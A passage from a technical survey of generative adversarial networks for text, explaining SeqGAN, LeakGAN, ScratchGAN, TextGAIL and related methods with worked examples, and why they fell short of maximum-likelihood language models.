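2. Sample sentences from it, and train the discriminator to tell them from the real ones.
3. Sample a new sentence. For each of its tokens, estimate the score that a sentence beginning this way would earn, and take a policy-gradient step with those estimates.
4. After one or more such steps, sample a fresh set of sentences, as many as there are real ones, and train the discriminator on both sets.
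5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until training converges.

Step 3 needs a score for an unfinished sentence, which the discriminator cannot supply. SeqGAN gets one from Monte Carlo rollouts. The program keeps the first $t$ tokens, has the generator finish the sentence $N$ times, and averages the discriminator's scores for the finished versions:

$$Q(y_t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}D\big(Y^{(n)}\big),\qquad Y^{(n)}\text{ begins with }y_1,\dots,y_t$$

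For the last token, $Q$ is simply the discriminator's score for the sentence. The update then weights each token by its own estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\sum_{t=1}^{T}Q(y_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log G_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

Suppose the generator writes "The cat drank the piano", and the discriminator scores it 0.04. With three rollouts per token, the estimates might look like this:

| Token | Three completions and their scores | $Q$ | $Q-0.41$ |
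|---|---|---|---|
| The | The rain stopped last night (0.85); The dog ran home fast (0.60); The man old the is (0.05) | 0.50 | +0.09 |
| cat | The cat slept all day (0.80); The cat sat on it (0.60); The cat of of the (0.04) | 0.48 | +0.07 |
| drank | The cat drank the milk (0.80); The cat drank some water (0.70); The cat drank a Tuesday (0.06) | 0.52 | +0.11 |
| the | The cat drank the milk (0.80); The cat drank the water (0.70); The cat drank the window (0.03) | 0.51 | +0.10 |
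| piano | None needed | 0.04 | −0.37 |

Without rollouts, all five tokens would get a score of 0.04, and the update would treat "cat" and "piano" the same. With rollouts, the score drops at "piano", the word that ruined the sentence. The last column subtracts a baseline of 0.41, which makes the update lower the probability of "piano" in this position and raise the probability of the other four words in theirs. SeqGAN's published update has no baseline, so "piano" becomes less likely only because the update reinforces words like "milk" about twenty times as strongly when the generator samples them.

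The estimates depend on the generator as well as the discriminator. If the generator can't yet finish a sentence about a cat, "cat" gets a low estimate even if it was a good choice, which is one reason to start from a model that already writes passable text. Rollouts also take a lot of computation. With 16 per position, a 20-token sentence requires 304 extra completions.

Yu and colleagues found that SeqGAN's stability depended heavily on the balance between generator and discriminator training. When they updated the generator many times per discriminator update, it improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Training was stable when they retrained the discriminator immediately after each generator update. Training improved further when they repeatedly paired the same real sentences with new sets of generated ones.

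To measure SeqGAN's quality, Yu and colleagues built an artificial language. An LSTM with random weights, called the oracle, generated 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens as training data, and later computed how probable each trained generator's outputs were. SeqGAN's average negative log-probability was 8.74, against 9.04 for maximum likelihood (lower is better). In a test on real language, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether poems were written by humans. They accepted SeqGAN's poems as human 54% of the time, the maximum-likelihood model's 42% and real ones 60%. Yu and colleagues claimed performance comparable to human poets, though the test used only 20 poems from each source.

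### When nearly every sample scores badly

A weak generator writes bad sentences, and a competent discriminator scores almost all of them near zero. The policy gradient is scaled by these scores, so it becomes very small. Che, Li and colleagues (2017) reported in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* that even a carefully pretrained generator had difficulty getting positive, stable rewards. In their view, the discriminator could tell good samples from bad almost perfectly, but passing that information to the generator was notoriously hard.

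Their system, MaliGAN, converts each score into $r=D/(1-D)$, which equals the density ratio when the discriminator is optimal, and divides by the batch total. Sentence $i$ then gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}-b$$

where $b$ is a baseline. Suppose four sentences score 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04. The first three shares are 0.14 each and the last is 0.58, so with $b=0.25$ the weights become −0.11, −0.11, −0.11 and +0.33. The update now has a useful size although the discriminator rejected everything. (Che and colleagues raised $b$ slowly from 0 to 1 and wrote that the weights sum to zero at 1. By their own formula, that happens at 1 divided by the number of sentences.)

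For longer sequences, MaliGAN takes the first $N$ words of a real sentence and has the generator finish it several times, with $N$ shrinking as training goes on. It compares each completion only with others that share the same beginning, because one sample with a huge ratio could otherwise take nearly all the weight in a batch. GRPO, published seven years later, similarly compares answers to the same prompt. Che and colleagues claimed a perplexity of 123.8 on the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of news text, against 138.2 for maximum likelihood. Microsoft's *Boundary-seeking GANs* independently derives a policy gradient from the same ratio.

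RankGAN, from Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, replaced the real-or-fake verdict with a ranking. Its designers thought a binary verdict too restrictive for something as varied as language. The ranker turns each sentence into a vector of features and computes $\alpha(s\mid u)$, the cosine similarity between a sentence $s$ and a human-written reference $u$. A generated sentence then competes with a set $C$ of human-written ones:

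$$P(s\mid u,C)=\frac{e^{\gamma\alpha(s\mid u)}}{\sum_{s'\in C\cup\{s\}}e^{\gamma\alpha(s'\mid u)}}$$

The reward is the average of $P$ over several references. If a generated sentence has a similarity of 0.5 and its single human competitor has 0.7, the reward is 0.45 with $\gamma=1$ and 0.12 with $\gamma=10$. With one competitor, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model that reward models use, with $\gamma\alpha$ as the score. Lin and colleagues kept SeqGAN's rollouts. They reported that human judges gave RankGAN's poems an average score of 4.52, compared with 3.58 for SeqGAN's and 6.69 for real poems. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues) later used a discriminator that judges which of two samples is better.

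Normalizing or ranking the scores keeps the updates large, but it does not make the discriminator more accurate about which of two bad sentences is better. The generator still trains mostly on noise if the discriminator orders such sentences almost at random.

### More feedback than one number

A single score also contains little information about a long sentence. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017) noted in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* that earlier results were limited to texts of about 20 words or fewer. They observed that reinforcement learning usually treats the source of the reward as a black box, whereas the discriminator is a network whose internals can be inspected. Their discriminator computes a vector of features $f$, then passes a weighted sum of those features through $\sigma$ to produce the score. Their system, LeakGAN, gives the generator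 the whole vector.

The generator has two modules, the Manager and the Worker. At every step, the Manager receives the discriminator's features of the text so far and outputs a goal, which is a direction in feature space. The Worker combines the last four goals with its own state to choose the next word. The Manager is trained to output directions that lead to high scores, and the Worker's reward depends on how closely the features moved in the Manager's direction. LeakGAN's generator needs these features for every word it writes, so the discriminator is still needed after training, unlike in an ordinary GAN.

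Guo and colleagues added some practical fixes. To keep a strong discriminator from shrinking the rewards to nothing, they threw away the scores and kept only the ranks. The sentence ranked $i$-th out of $B$ gets

$$R_i=\sigma\big(12\,(0.5-i/B)\big)$$

With four sentences, the rewards are 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.002, whatever the discriminator's original scores. Training also included one epoch of maximum likelihood after every 15 adversarial epochs, to counter mode collapse and keep the generator near its starting point. The sampling temperature was lower after training than during it.

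In the LeakGAN paper's human test, 62 people judged 55% of LeakGAN's news sentences to be real, compared with 24% of SeqGAN's and 65% of actual news sentences. The test did not include a maximum-likelihood model. On the oracle's artificial language, LeakGAN was already ahead of its rivals after pretraining, so some of its advantage came from its architecture rather than adversarial training.

Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai (2018) instead changed the task in *MaskGAN*, deleting parts of a real text and having the generator fill in the gaps. Their discriminator scores every word separately, so it can identify one wrong word in an otherwise perfect sentence, whereas a single score for the whole sentence would penalize every word in it.

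Word-by-word scoring made some errors hard to locate. Suppose the generator fills a gap to produce "the director director guided the series". One "director" must be wrong, but the discriminator could not determine which from the completed sentence alone, because the original might have been "the associate director guided the series" or "the director expertly guided the series". It gave both words the same probability of being real, so the generator received no clear signal against the repetition. Fedus and colleagues solved this by also giving the discriminator the text with its gaps, so that it could identify the original words.

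The reward for each word is $\log D$, and a word also gets credit for the discounted rewards of the words after it. A learned critic predicts this total, and using its prediction as a baseline cut the variance of the gradient estimates by a factor of ten. MaskGAN still depended on maximum-likelihood pretraining, first as an ordinary language model and then on the gap-filling task. The starting model was the best of 500 runs.

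Fedus and colleagues paid people to compare samples generated from scratch. On film reviews, raters preferred MaskGAN's samples in 44% of comparisons and those from the same network trained by maximum likelihood in 18%. On the Penn Treebank, the split was 35% to 26%. Fedus and colleagues also acknowledged some mode collapse, since MaskGAN's output contained fewer distinct four-word sequences.

### Keeping the text differentiable

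A separate line of work kept the discriminator's gradient by replacing the sampled token with a smooth approximation. *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016), by Kusner and Hernández-Lobato, introduced this to GANs two months after SeqGAN. The method rests on a way of separating the randomness from the parameters. Let $u_i$ be the generator's logit for token $i$, and add to it a random number $g_i$ from a fixed distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The token with the largest total is then an exact sample from the generator's probabilities. Choosing the largest is still a sudden jump, so the method replaces that choice with a softmax:

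$$\hat y_i=\frac{\exp\big((u_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((u_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Suppose the probabilities of "milk", "water" and "piano" are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3. At $\tau=1$ the output is 58% milk, 37% water and 5% piano. At $\tau=0.1$ it is 99% milk and 1% water, which is nearly a real token. At both settings, a small change in a logit produces a small change in the output, so the discriminator's gradient can pass through.

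Lowering $\tau$ improves the approximation but makes the gradient noisier. Nie and colleagues worked with the inverse, $\beta=1/\tau$, and noted that the gradient's variance grows as $\beta^2$. Their system, RelGAN, therefore starts training at $\beta=1$ and raises it exponentially to a maximum, so if the maximum is 100, $\beta$ is 10 halfway through. They found that a higher maximum gave more varied text of lower quality, so this setting controls the trade-off between variety and quality.

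Nie and colleagues also noticed that the discriminator's loss in earlier text GANs fell almost to its minimum within a few iterations, which suggested that the generators were too weak. They replaced the generator's LSTM with a network that uses attention over several memory slots. Their discriminator scores each sentence through several different sets of word vectors and averages the results, in the hope that each set captures a different aspect of the text. It is trained to raise $\log\sigma(D(\text{real})-D(\text{generated}))$, which is the pairwise objective of a reward model with real text as the preferred answer.

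RelGAN needed no rollouts, but its generator still required several epochs of maximum-likelihood pretraining. Nie and colleagues claimed that it was the first GAN of this type to produce realistic text. *A survey on text generation using generative adversarial networks* (2022) agrees that RelGAN clearly outperformed the 2016 model. Reported scores on the oracle test fell from 8.74 for SeqGAN to 8.25 for RankGAN, 7.04 for LeakGAN and 6.68 for RelGAN, while the oracle's own sequences scored 5.75. These scores average only over what a generator produces, so one that repeated a few highly probable sequences would do very well.

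In Kumar and Tsvetkov's *End-to-End Differentiable GANs for Text Generation* (2020), the generator outputs a pretrained word vector for each position, rather than probabilities over tokens, and passes it straight to the discriminator. Gumbel-softmax has stayed in use longer than most of the systems from this period. *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) describes it for a modern architecture, along with a variant that gives the discriminator a true one-hot token but computes the gradient as if the token were soft.

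### ScratchGAN

Almost all of these systems began with maximum-likelihood pretraining, which makes it hard to tell how much they learned from the discriminator. de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, observed that the adversarial phase was often short and used a small learning rate, so the models probably stayed close to their pretrained state. Press, Bar and colleagues (2017), in *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training*, had already trained a model without pretraining to write one character at a time, but they relied on a curriculum of gradually longer texts. ScratchGAN, the model from the 2019 paper, writes whole words and uses neither maximum-likelihood pretraining nor a curriculum, though part of each word's vector comes from GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors.

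Its discriminator is an LSTM that reads a sentence from left to right and, after each token, estimates the probability that the text so far is real. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t=2D(\hat y_t\mid \hat y_{<t})-1$$

which runs from −1 for certainly generated to +1 for certainly real. Each token's total return adds the later rewards at a discount, $R_t=\sum_{s\ge t}\gamma^{s-t}r_s$. For a beginner, this is a big improvement over a score for the whole sentence. Nearly every complete sentence from an untrained generator is obviously fake, but some of its first few words may pass.

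If the discriminator outputs 0.5 after each of the first four words of "The cat drank the piano" and 0.04 after "piano", the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and −0.92. The best model for news text used $\gamma=0.23$, which gives "piano" a return of −0.92, the preceding "the" −0.21 and "drank" −0.05. The best model for Wikipedia text used $\gamma=0.79$, which would make those returns −0.92, −0.73 and −0.57. The news model trained almost entirely on the immediate reward, and the penalty for a mistake three words later counted for about 1% of its full value.

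The discriminator scores every prefix in one pass, so no rollouts are needed. Because the reward is bounded, a single lucky sample cannot dominate an update, as it could with a raw density ratio. But if every token scored −1, all the returns from a given position would be equal and would provide no signal for preferring one word over another.

ScratchGAN also used large batches, with 512 sentences for news and 768 for Wikipedia. Policy gradients are noisy, but a generator can produce as many samples as compute allows, and going from 64 to 512 cuts the standard error of the gradient by a factor of 2.8. ScratchGAN used a moving average of past returns as the baseline.

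De Masson d'Autume and colleagues kept the discriminator from memorizing the training sentences by regularizing it with layer normalization, a penalty on large weights, and dropout, which randomly blanks some of the network's inputs during training. They also had to give the discriminator an explicit signal for each word's position. Without that signal, the generator learned to avoid short and long sentences and the discriminator failed to correct it, although an LSTM should in theory be able to detect sentences of unusual length.

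To see how much each part helped, they added the parts one at a time and measured the distance between real and generated sentences in the feature space of a separate network. Larger batches helped most, and regularizing the discriminator also helped substantially. The full system reached a distance of 0.015, compared with 0.084 for an earlier design that also scored every token but used smaller batches and, in this test, no pretraining. None of the 50 runs with different random seeds diverged or collapsed.

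Many other ideas failed or made no difference:

- Five discriminator updates per generator update did not work.
- Neither did starting with a simple discriminator and swapping in a stronger one later. They suspected that the two networks have to develop together to stay in balance.
- Ensembles of discriminators, and training against past versions of either network, did no better than a single pair.
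- On the small Penn Treebank, the discriminator quickly overfitted.

de Masson d'Autume and colleagues claimed to be the first to train a word-level language GAN successfully from scratch, with results comparable to maximum likelihood on measures of quality and diversity, though not on perplexity. Crediting Che and colleagues, they also pointed to the identity that links the two kinds of training: with the true density ratio $p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{gen}}$ as the reward, the policy gradient is the maximum-likelihood gradient.

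Maximum likelihood computes that gradient directly from real sentences, with no discriminator and no sampling from the generator. A text GAN therefore has to gain something from learning its reward. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues proposed that a discriminator generalizes, so it can give useful scores to sensible sentences that are not in the training data. Their experiments compared whole systems and did not test this idea separately.

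## Why text GANs did worse than maximum likelihood

In 2018, three groups compared text GANs with maximum likelihood more carefully than the GANs' designers had, and none found a GAN that was clearly better than an ordinary language model. Many of the earlier papers had measured the quality of single sentences and ignored the variety of the whole output, which accounts for the early claims of success. But it doesn't explain why adversarial training made most generators worse, when in theory it can teach a generator everything that maximum likelihood teaches.

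### Scores that ignored variety

Yu and colleagues' oracle test can reward a generator for repeating a few highly probable sequences. BLEU, the usual measure for real text, has the same flaw. It is roughly the share of short word sequences in the generated text that also occur in a set of real sentences, so a generator can get a perfect score by repeating one good sentence.

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed how easy the oracle test is to beat. They took a model trained by maximum likelihood and lowered its sampling temperature, with no further training:

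| Generator | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

(Yu and colleagues had reported 9.04 for maximum likelihood, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) At a temperature of 0.4, the model scores lower, and so better, than every GAN in the table. It also scores lower than the oracle's own sequences, which score 5.75, so a lower score doesn't always mean a closer match to the data. At a temperature of 0.001, the model produces the same sequence almost every time.

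Human ratings can have the same gap. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) pointed out that raters usually see one sentence at a time, so a generator that repeats a few good sentences would score well. This limits what we can conclude from the human tests in the early papers.

BLEU is a poor measure even of quality. One of the GANs that Semeniuta and colleagues trained wrote sentences like "a young woman is sitting on a into into", and human raters gave its output 1.4 out of 5. Its BLEU score was 0.197, close to the 0.204 of an ordinary language model that the raters gave 3.37.

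De Masson d'Autume and colleagues showed the limits of BLEU with an old-fashioned 5-gram model, which chooses each word by looking only at the four before it. Its BLEU score, based on sequences of up to five words, was 20.67, close to the 20.73 for real text, yet one of its sentences begins "The bridge opens fire Dallas". Any five consecutive words tend to look plausible because the model was built to get them right, and BLEU checks nothing longer.

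Caccia and colleagues also lowered a language model's temperature until its BLEU score matched that of real news text. The resulting sentences were often incoherent. To get consistently good sentences, they had to lower the temperature further, until the model's BLEU score was twice that of real text.

### The temperature sweep

One model may write better sentences while another produces more variety, so measuring variety separately doesn't settle which model is better. Changing the sampling temperature trades one for the other without retraining. Caccia and colleagues therefore generated text from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against variety as a curve. If one model's curve shows higher quality at every level of variety, that model is better whatever the user wants. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much variety the user needs.

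For news text, they measured variety with Self-BLEU, which uses a model's other outputs as the reference set. A high Self-BLEU score means that the model's sentences resemble each other. Some of the results, for sequences of up to five words, were:

| Source of text | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
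| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

LeakGAN does worse than maximum likelihood in both columns. SeqGAN has more variety than maximum likelihood at this temperature, so the table alone isn't enough to rank those two. The temperature sweep put maximum likelihood ahead of all these GANs.

Given BLEU's problems, Caccia and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other measures. The language-model score is the probability that a model trained on real text assigns to the generated sentences. For the reverse score, they trained a new language model on the generated sentences and tested it on real ones. If a generator never writes about football, a model trained on its output will do badly on football reports, so missing variety makes this score worse. Maximum likelihood again beat every GAN at every level of variety.

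The GANs got more tuning than the maximum-likelihood models. Caccia and colleagues built a GAN in which they could turn the main ideas of the period on or off, including pretraining, LeakGAN's shared features, per-token scores, a learned baseline, and alternation between adversarial and likelihood training. They ran 300 trials on each dataset to find the best combination, and one-sixth as many for maximum likelihood. The best GANs had the smallest learning rate and a lot of pretraining, so adversarial training changed them the least.

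As soon as adversarial updates began, the entropy of the generator's output dropped sharply, and the generator gave much lower probabilities to held-out real text. This looks like the effect of lowering the sampling temperature. If so, much of the early GANs' apparent progress could have been achieved by lowering the temperature of a model trained with maximum likelihood, without adversarial training.

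Raising the temperature during training, which the LeakGAN paper had recommended for variety, reduced variety further. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature. At higher temperatures, the generators adapted to the extra randomness by sharpening their own distributions, so their text was less varied when sampled normally.

One weakness of the temperature sweep is that it changes the odds of each word separately rather than the odds of whole sentences, and it cuts too much variety from the beginnings of sentences. Other ways of trading variety for quality, such as rejecting sentences to which the model assigns low probability, gave slightly better results but took far more computation. Maximum likelihood stayed ahead of the GANs with those methods too.

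### Other comparisons

Semeniuta and colleagues tested GANs on about 600,000 short English sentences. They tried up to 100 settings for each model, then retrained the best version seven times because GAN results varied a lot with the random seed. They mainly measured Fréchet distance, which uses a separate network to turn sentences into vectors and compares the distributions of vectors for real and generated text.

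The language model's Fréchet distance was 0.273, and that of the best GAN, a simple version of SeqGAN without rollouts, was 0.316. Human raters gave the GAN 3.49 and the language model 3.37, a difference smaller than the spread of 0.22 between runs. The GAN's reverse score was clearly worse, at 94.6 against 80.3. When Semeniuta and colleagues searched for the settings with the smallest Fréchet distance, the best ones used the lowest learning rate available for the adversarial phase, so the GAN did best with almost no adversarial training.

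In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (2018), Tevet, Habib and colleagues measured how well GANs predict real text. Some GANs output only a chosen character and no usable probabilities, so they gave the generator a real passage, sampled its next character 2,000 times, and used the frequencies as probabilities. SeqGAN scored 1.85 bits per character (the base-2 logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better) after pretraining and 1.99 after full adversarial training, equivalent to going from an even choice among 3.6 characters to one among 4.0. Its score kept getting worse as adversarial training went on. The best language model at the time scored 1.19, equivalent to an even choice among 2.3 characters. The GAN that Press and colleagues had trained without pretraining scored 3.31, and random guessing scores 4.75.

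ScratchGAN was the strongest case for adversarial training in this period because it used no maximum-likelihood pretraining. On news text, its perplexity was 154, worse than the maximum-likelihood model's 42. On WikiText-103, a set of nearly four million Wikipedia sentences, it scored slightly better than the maximum-likelihood model on a version of the Fréchet distance. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues concluded that it had given up some local consistency, such as grammar, for slightly better overall meaning. Its samples shared fewer long word sequences with the training data than the maximum-likelihood model's did, so the improvement did not come from copying.

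### Do the measures favor maximum likelihood?

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues objected that perplexity favors models trained to minimize it. Maximum likelihood encourages a model to spread probability widely, whereas a discriminator penalizes a generator for implausible sentences. They suspected a similar bias in the language-model scores, because the models that compute them were also trained by maximum likelihood.

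The objection is fair and weakens the comparison of 154 with 42. A generator could write excellent sentences and still have terrible perplexity if it never wrote certain kinds of sentence. However, maximum likelihood also did better on measures that don't use likelihood, such as BLEU with Self-BLEU and Semeniuta and colleagues' Fréchet distance.

ScratchGAN's win on the Fréchet distance came from a comparison biased in its favor. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues chose the version of ScratchGAN with the lowest Fréchet distance on validation data, but chose the maximum-likelihood model by its perplexity. Each model then won on the measure used to select it. Semeniuta and colleagues ran a fairer test by tuning every model on the Fréchet distance, and the maximum-likelihood model won.

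### Exposure bias

Researchers turned to GANs largely to reduce exposure bias. A model trained only on real prefixes gets no practice continuing from its own words, so one odd word could lead to another until the text becomes incoherent. A GAN's generator continues from its own words during training, so it should learn to avoid or recover from such mistakes.

If exposure bias were the main problem with maximum likelihood, GANs should have the biggest advantage on longer texts. Caccia and colleagues found that maximum likelihood did better on both news sentences and shorter artificial ones, and concluded that adversarial training causes more problems than exposure bias. But their news sentences had at most about 50 words, which may be too short for errors to build up. Tevet and colleagues' results can't settle the question, because their method removes exposure bias by supplying a real prefix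 for every prediction.

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, tried to measure the effect of exposure bias directly. They trained one discriminator on text a model had generated in the normal way, and a second on text in which only the last token came from the model and everything before it was real. Exposure bias can't affect the second kind of text, since the model never continues from its own words.

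Both discriminators could distinguish generated text from real text fairly well. The first improved more as the text got longer, as one would expect if errors accumulate. So exposure bias probably exists, but much of what distinguishes generated text from real text is present without it. Exposure bias was only a modest problem for adversarial training to fix, and adversarial training had large drawbacks of its own.

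### Noisy gradients and lost variety

Suppose a generator gives the right next word a probability of 0.001. Maximum likelihood raises that probability the first time the word appears in the training data. A policy gradient can reward the word only after the generator samples it, which takes a thousand tries on average, and only if the discriminator then scores it as right.

The changes that improved GANs show that noise mattered. Larger batches, which average out the noise, helped ScratchGAN more than any other change. In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2020) gave SeqGAN a large pretrained generator and discriminator, and training diverged. Their own system also diverged when they removed PPO, which limits the size of each policy update, and its perplexity rose from 15 to 111.

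Noise can't be the whole explanation. ScratchGAN trained stably, but its perplexity was still far worse than maximum likelihood's. GANs that keep the text differentiable avoid policy gradients, and they did no better. In Semeniuta and colleagues' tests, the two differentiable GANs had worse (higher) Fréchet distances, 1.46 and 1.81, than the GANs trained with policy gradients, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.40. The comparison is not quite fair, because the policy-gradient GANs started from a pretrained language model. But Caccia and colleagues also found that maximum likelihood outperformed FM-GAN, the strongest differentiable text GAN at the time.

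A different, mode-seeking objective would not fully explain why GANs did worse. It would account for the fall in entropy and the poor reverse scores, but a generator that gave up variety for quality should do well against a language model with equally low variety. The GANs in the temperature sweep did worse in that comparison too, so they had lost variety without gaining enough quality in return.

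### Is a discriminator redundant?

Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, argued that even a text GAN that trained perfectly would be a roundabout way of maximizing likelihood. (NLP is natural language processing. The title of the published version is a more cautious question, *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*)

Let $p$ be the distribution of real text and $q$ the model's. Let $f$ be a discriminator whose output runs from 0 to 1, with high values for text that looks generated. Its advantage is

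$$\alpha(f)=\mathbb{E}_{q}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(x)]$$

A perfect discriminator has an advantage of 1, and one that guesses at random has an advantage of 0. The distinguishability of a model is the largest advantage that any discriminator in a given family can achieve. A GAN's generator is trained to minimize its distinguishability.

Making samples hard to distinguish from real data can conflict with maximizing likelihood. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modeling people's ages with a uniform distribution from 0 to some maximum $m$. The oldest living person was 119 when they wrote, and any smaller $m$ would assign that age zero probability, so the maximum-likelihood choice is 119. But samples from that model are easy to distinguish from real ages, because about 17% of them are 100 or older. A smaller $m$ would give more realistic samples, even though its likelihood would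 be zero.

They blame the conflict on the choice of model, since no uniform distribution looks much like real ages. It disappears for log-linear models, which have the form

$$q_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{Z_\theta}\exp\Big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i(x)\Big)$$

Here each $f_i$ is a feature of the text, such as how often a certain word appears, $\theta_i$ is its weight, and $Z_\theta$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The last layer of a neural language model works this way, with the features computed by the layers below. Differentiating the KL divergence that maximum likelihood minimizes gives

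$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}=\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[f_i(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[f_i(x)]=\alpha(f_i)$$

The maximum-likelihood gradient for each weight is the advantage that a discriminator would get from the corresponding feature. If "the" makes up 5% of real words but 3% of the model's, a discriminator can use the shortage to identify generated text, and maximum likelihood raises the weight of "the" because of the same shortage. The divergence is convex in the weights, so any local minimum is a global one, and there no feature gives a discriminator any advantage. A GAN that converged within this family of models would therefore reach the maximum-likelihood solution. For a model of word frequencies, counting words gives that solution.

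A neural network's features are not fixed in advance, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also proved a more general result. Take any model $q$ and any discriminator $f$ with an advantage of at least $a$ over the training data. Then build a new model that makes suspicious text less likely:

$$q'(x)=\frac{q(x)\,e^{-a f(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-af(x)}\big]$$

The new model's average loss on the training data is lower by at least $a^2/2$. To see why, write the improvement as

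$$a\,\alpha(f)-\big(a\,\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]+\log Z\big)$$

with the advantage measured on the training data. The first term is at least $a^2$. The bracket is at most $a^2/2$, which follows from two standard inequalities, $\log r\le r-1$ and $e^{-r}\le 1-r+r^2/2$ for $r\geq 0$.

Suppose a model repeats a word by mistake in 30% of its sentences and real writers do so in 10%. A discriminator that flags such sentences has an advantage of 0.2. The new model multiplies the probability of every sentence with a repetition by $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82, and rescales. Repetitions fall from 30% to 26% of sentences, and the loss falls by 0.036, which is more than the guaranteed 0.02. A new discriminator can then find the remaining errors, and the process repeats.

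Conversely, if another model $q'$ has a lower loss than $q$, and their probabilities never differ by more than some constant factor, then a suitably rescaled version of $\log(q/q')$ is a discriminator with a positive advantage over $q$. A discriminator can therefore tell a model's text from the training data exactly when the model's likelihood can be improved.

Computing $Z$ for whole sentences requires summing over every possible sentence. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid this with a discriminator that takes a real prefix plus one more token and classifies that token as real or the model's. The sum is then over the vocabulary only. If the discriminator's advantage is $b$ per token, each round lowers the loss on an $N$-token sequence by at least $Nb^2/2$. The loss can't go below zero, so the process must end. If the loss starts at 4 per token and the process stops when the discriminator's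 advantage is below 0.1, it takes at most 800 rounds.

Each round adds another network to the model, because $q'$ has to evaluate $f$ whenever it generates text. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues conclude that one might as well train a larger language model from the start. They also suggest that GANs did better with images because a GAN never has to compute the probability of an output. This was very convenient for images, but for text that probability is easy to compute.

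The argument assumes that the model can incorporate the discriminator, so the two must be similar in power. It also concerns the loss on the training data. A discriminator that had memorized the training sentences would have a large advantage, and building it into the model would lower the training loss without improving the model's writing. The efficient version uses only real prefixes, so it doesn't involve exposure bias. A method that ends up equivalent to maximum likelihood should also match its results. The theorem therefore explains why text GANs had so little to gain, but their worse results must have come from training that didn't reach that equivalence.

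### Stronger discriminators

The theorem does not rule out a discriminator that has information the generator lacks. Wu and colleagues suspected that earlier text GANs had failed because their discriminators gave unreliable guidance. Caccia and colleagues had already found a hint of this. Filtering a language model's output with a trained discriminator hardly improved the trade-off between quality and variety.

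Wu and colleagues' system, TextGAIL, uses RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with 125 million parameters, as its discriminator and GPT-2, which is similar in size, as its generator. The discriminator compares a real text with a generated one for the same prompt, and the probability it gives to the generated text is the reward. Human-written texts, which get a fixed reward of 2, make up 30% of the texts in each generator update at the start, and this share falls as training continues.

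They compared TextGAIL with GPT-2 trained by maximum likelihood on the same data. Human raters chose between the two on four tasks:

| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Write a sentence using three given words | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| Write the ending of a story | 60.5% | 23.4% |
| Write an image caption, no prompt | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| Write a news sentence, no prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% |

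TextGAIL has a large advantage over maximum likelihood on the two tasks with a prompt, but the differences on the other two tasks are not statistically significant. When there is a prompt, the discriminator can also check whether the text fits it.

To find out what the discriminator had learned, Wu and colleagues had it choose between a sensible and a senseless ending for stories from a different dataset. It was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for GPT-2 when picking the ending to which it assigned the higher probability. A discriminator with the same architecture and adversarial training but no pretraining scored 51.2%, close to chance, so its rewards evidently had little to do with whether a story made sense. If the small discriminators of 2016 to 2019 were similar, the scores used to train their generators had the same flaw.

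However, TextGAIL's results do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The GPT-2 baseline had no access to what RoBERTa had learned, so some of the gain may come from that extra knowledge. Training on human-written texts with a fixed reward is also a form of maximum likelihood, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, and without those texts perplexity rose from 15 to 133.

One of the TextGAIL paper's automatic measures favors GANs, much as perplexity favors language models. A new RoBERTa classifier, trained to detect generated text, was right about 94% of the time for the maximum-likelihood model and 77% for TextGAIL. But TextGAIL had trained against a discriminator that started as the same RoBERTa model, so it may have learned to avoid the features that RoBERTa in particular detects, which makes the human preferences better evidence.

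### Sampling where the discriminator is reliable

Scialom and colleagues found another weakness that affects even pretrained discriminators. They trained several discriminators on summaries from the same generator, sampled at different temperatures, and measured the average probability of being human that each one gave to different texts:

| Discriminator trained on | Human text | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
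|---|---|---|---|
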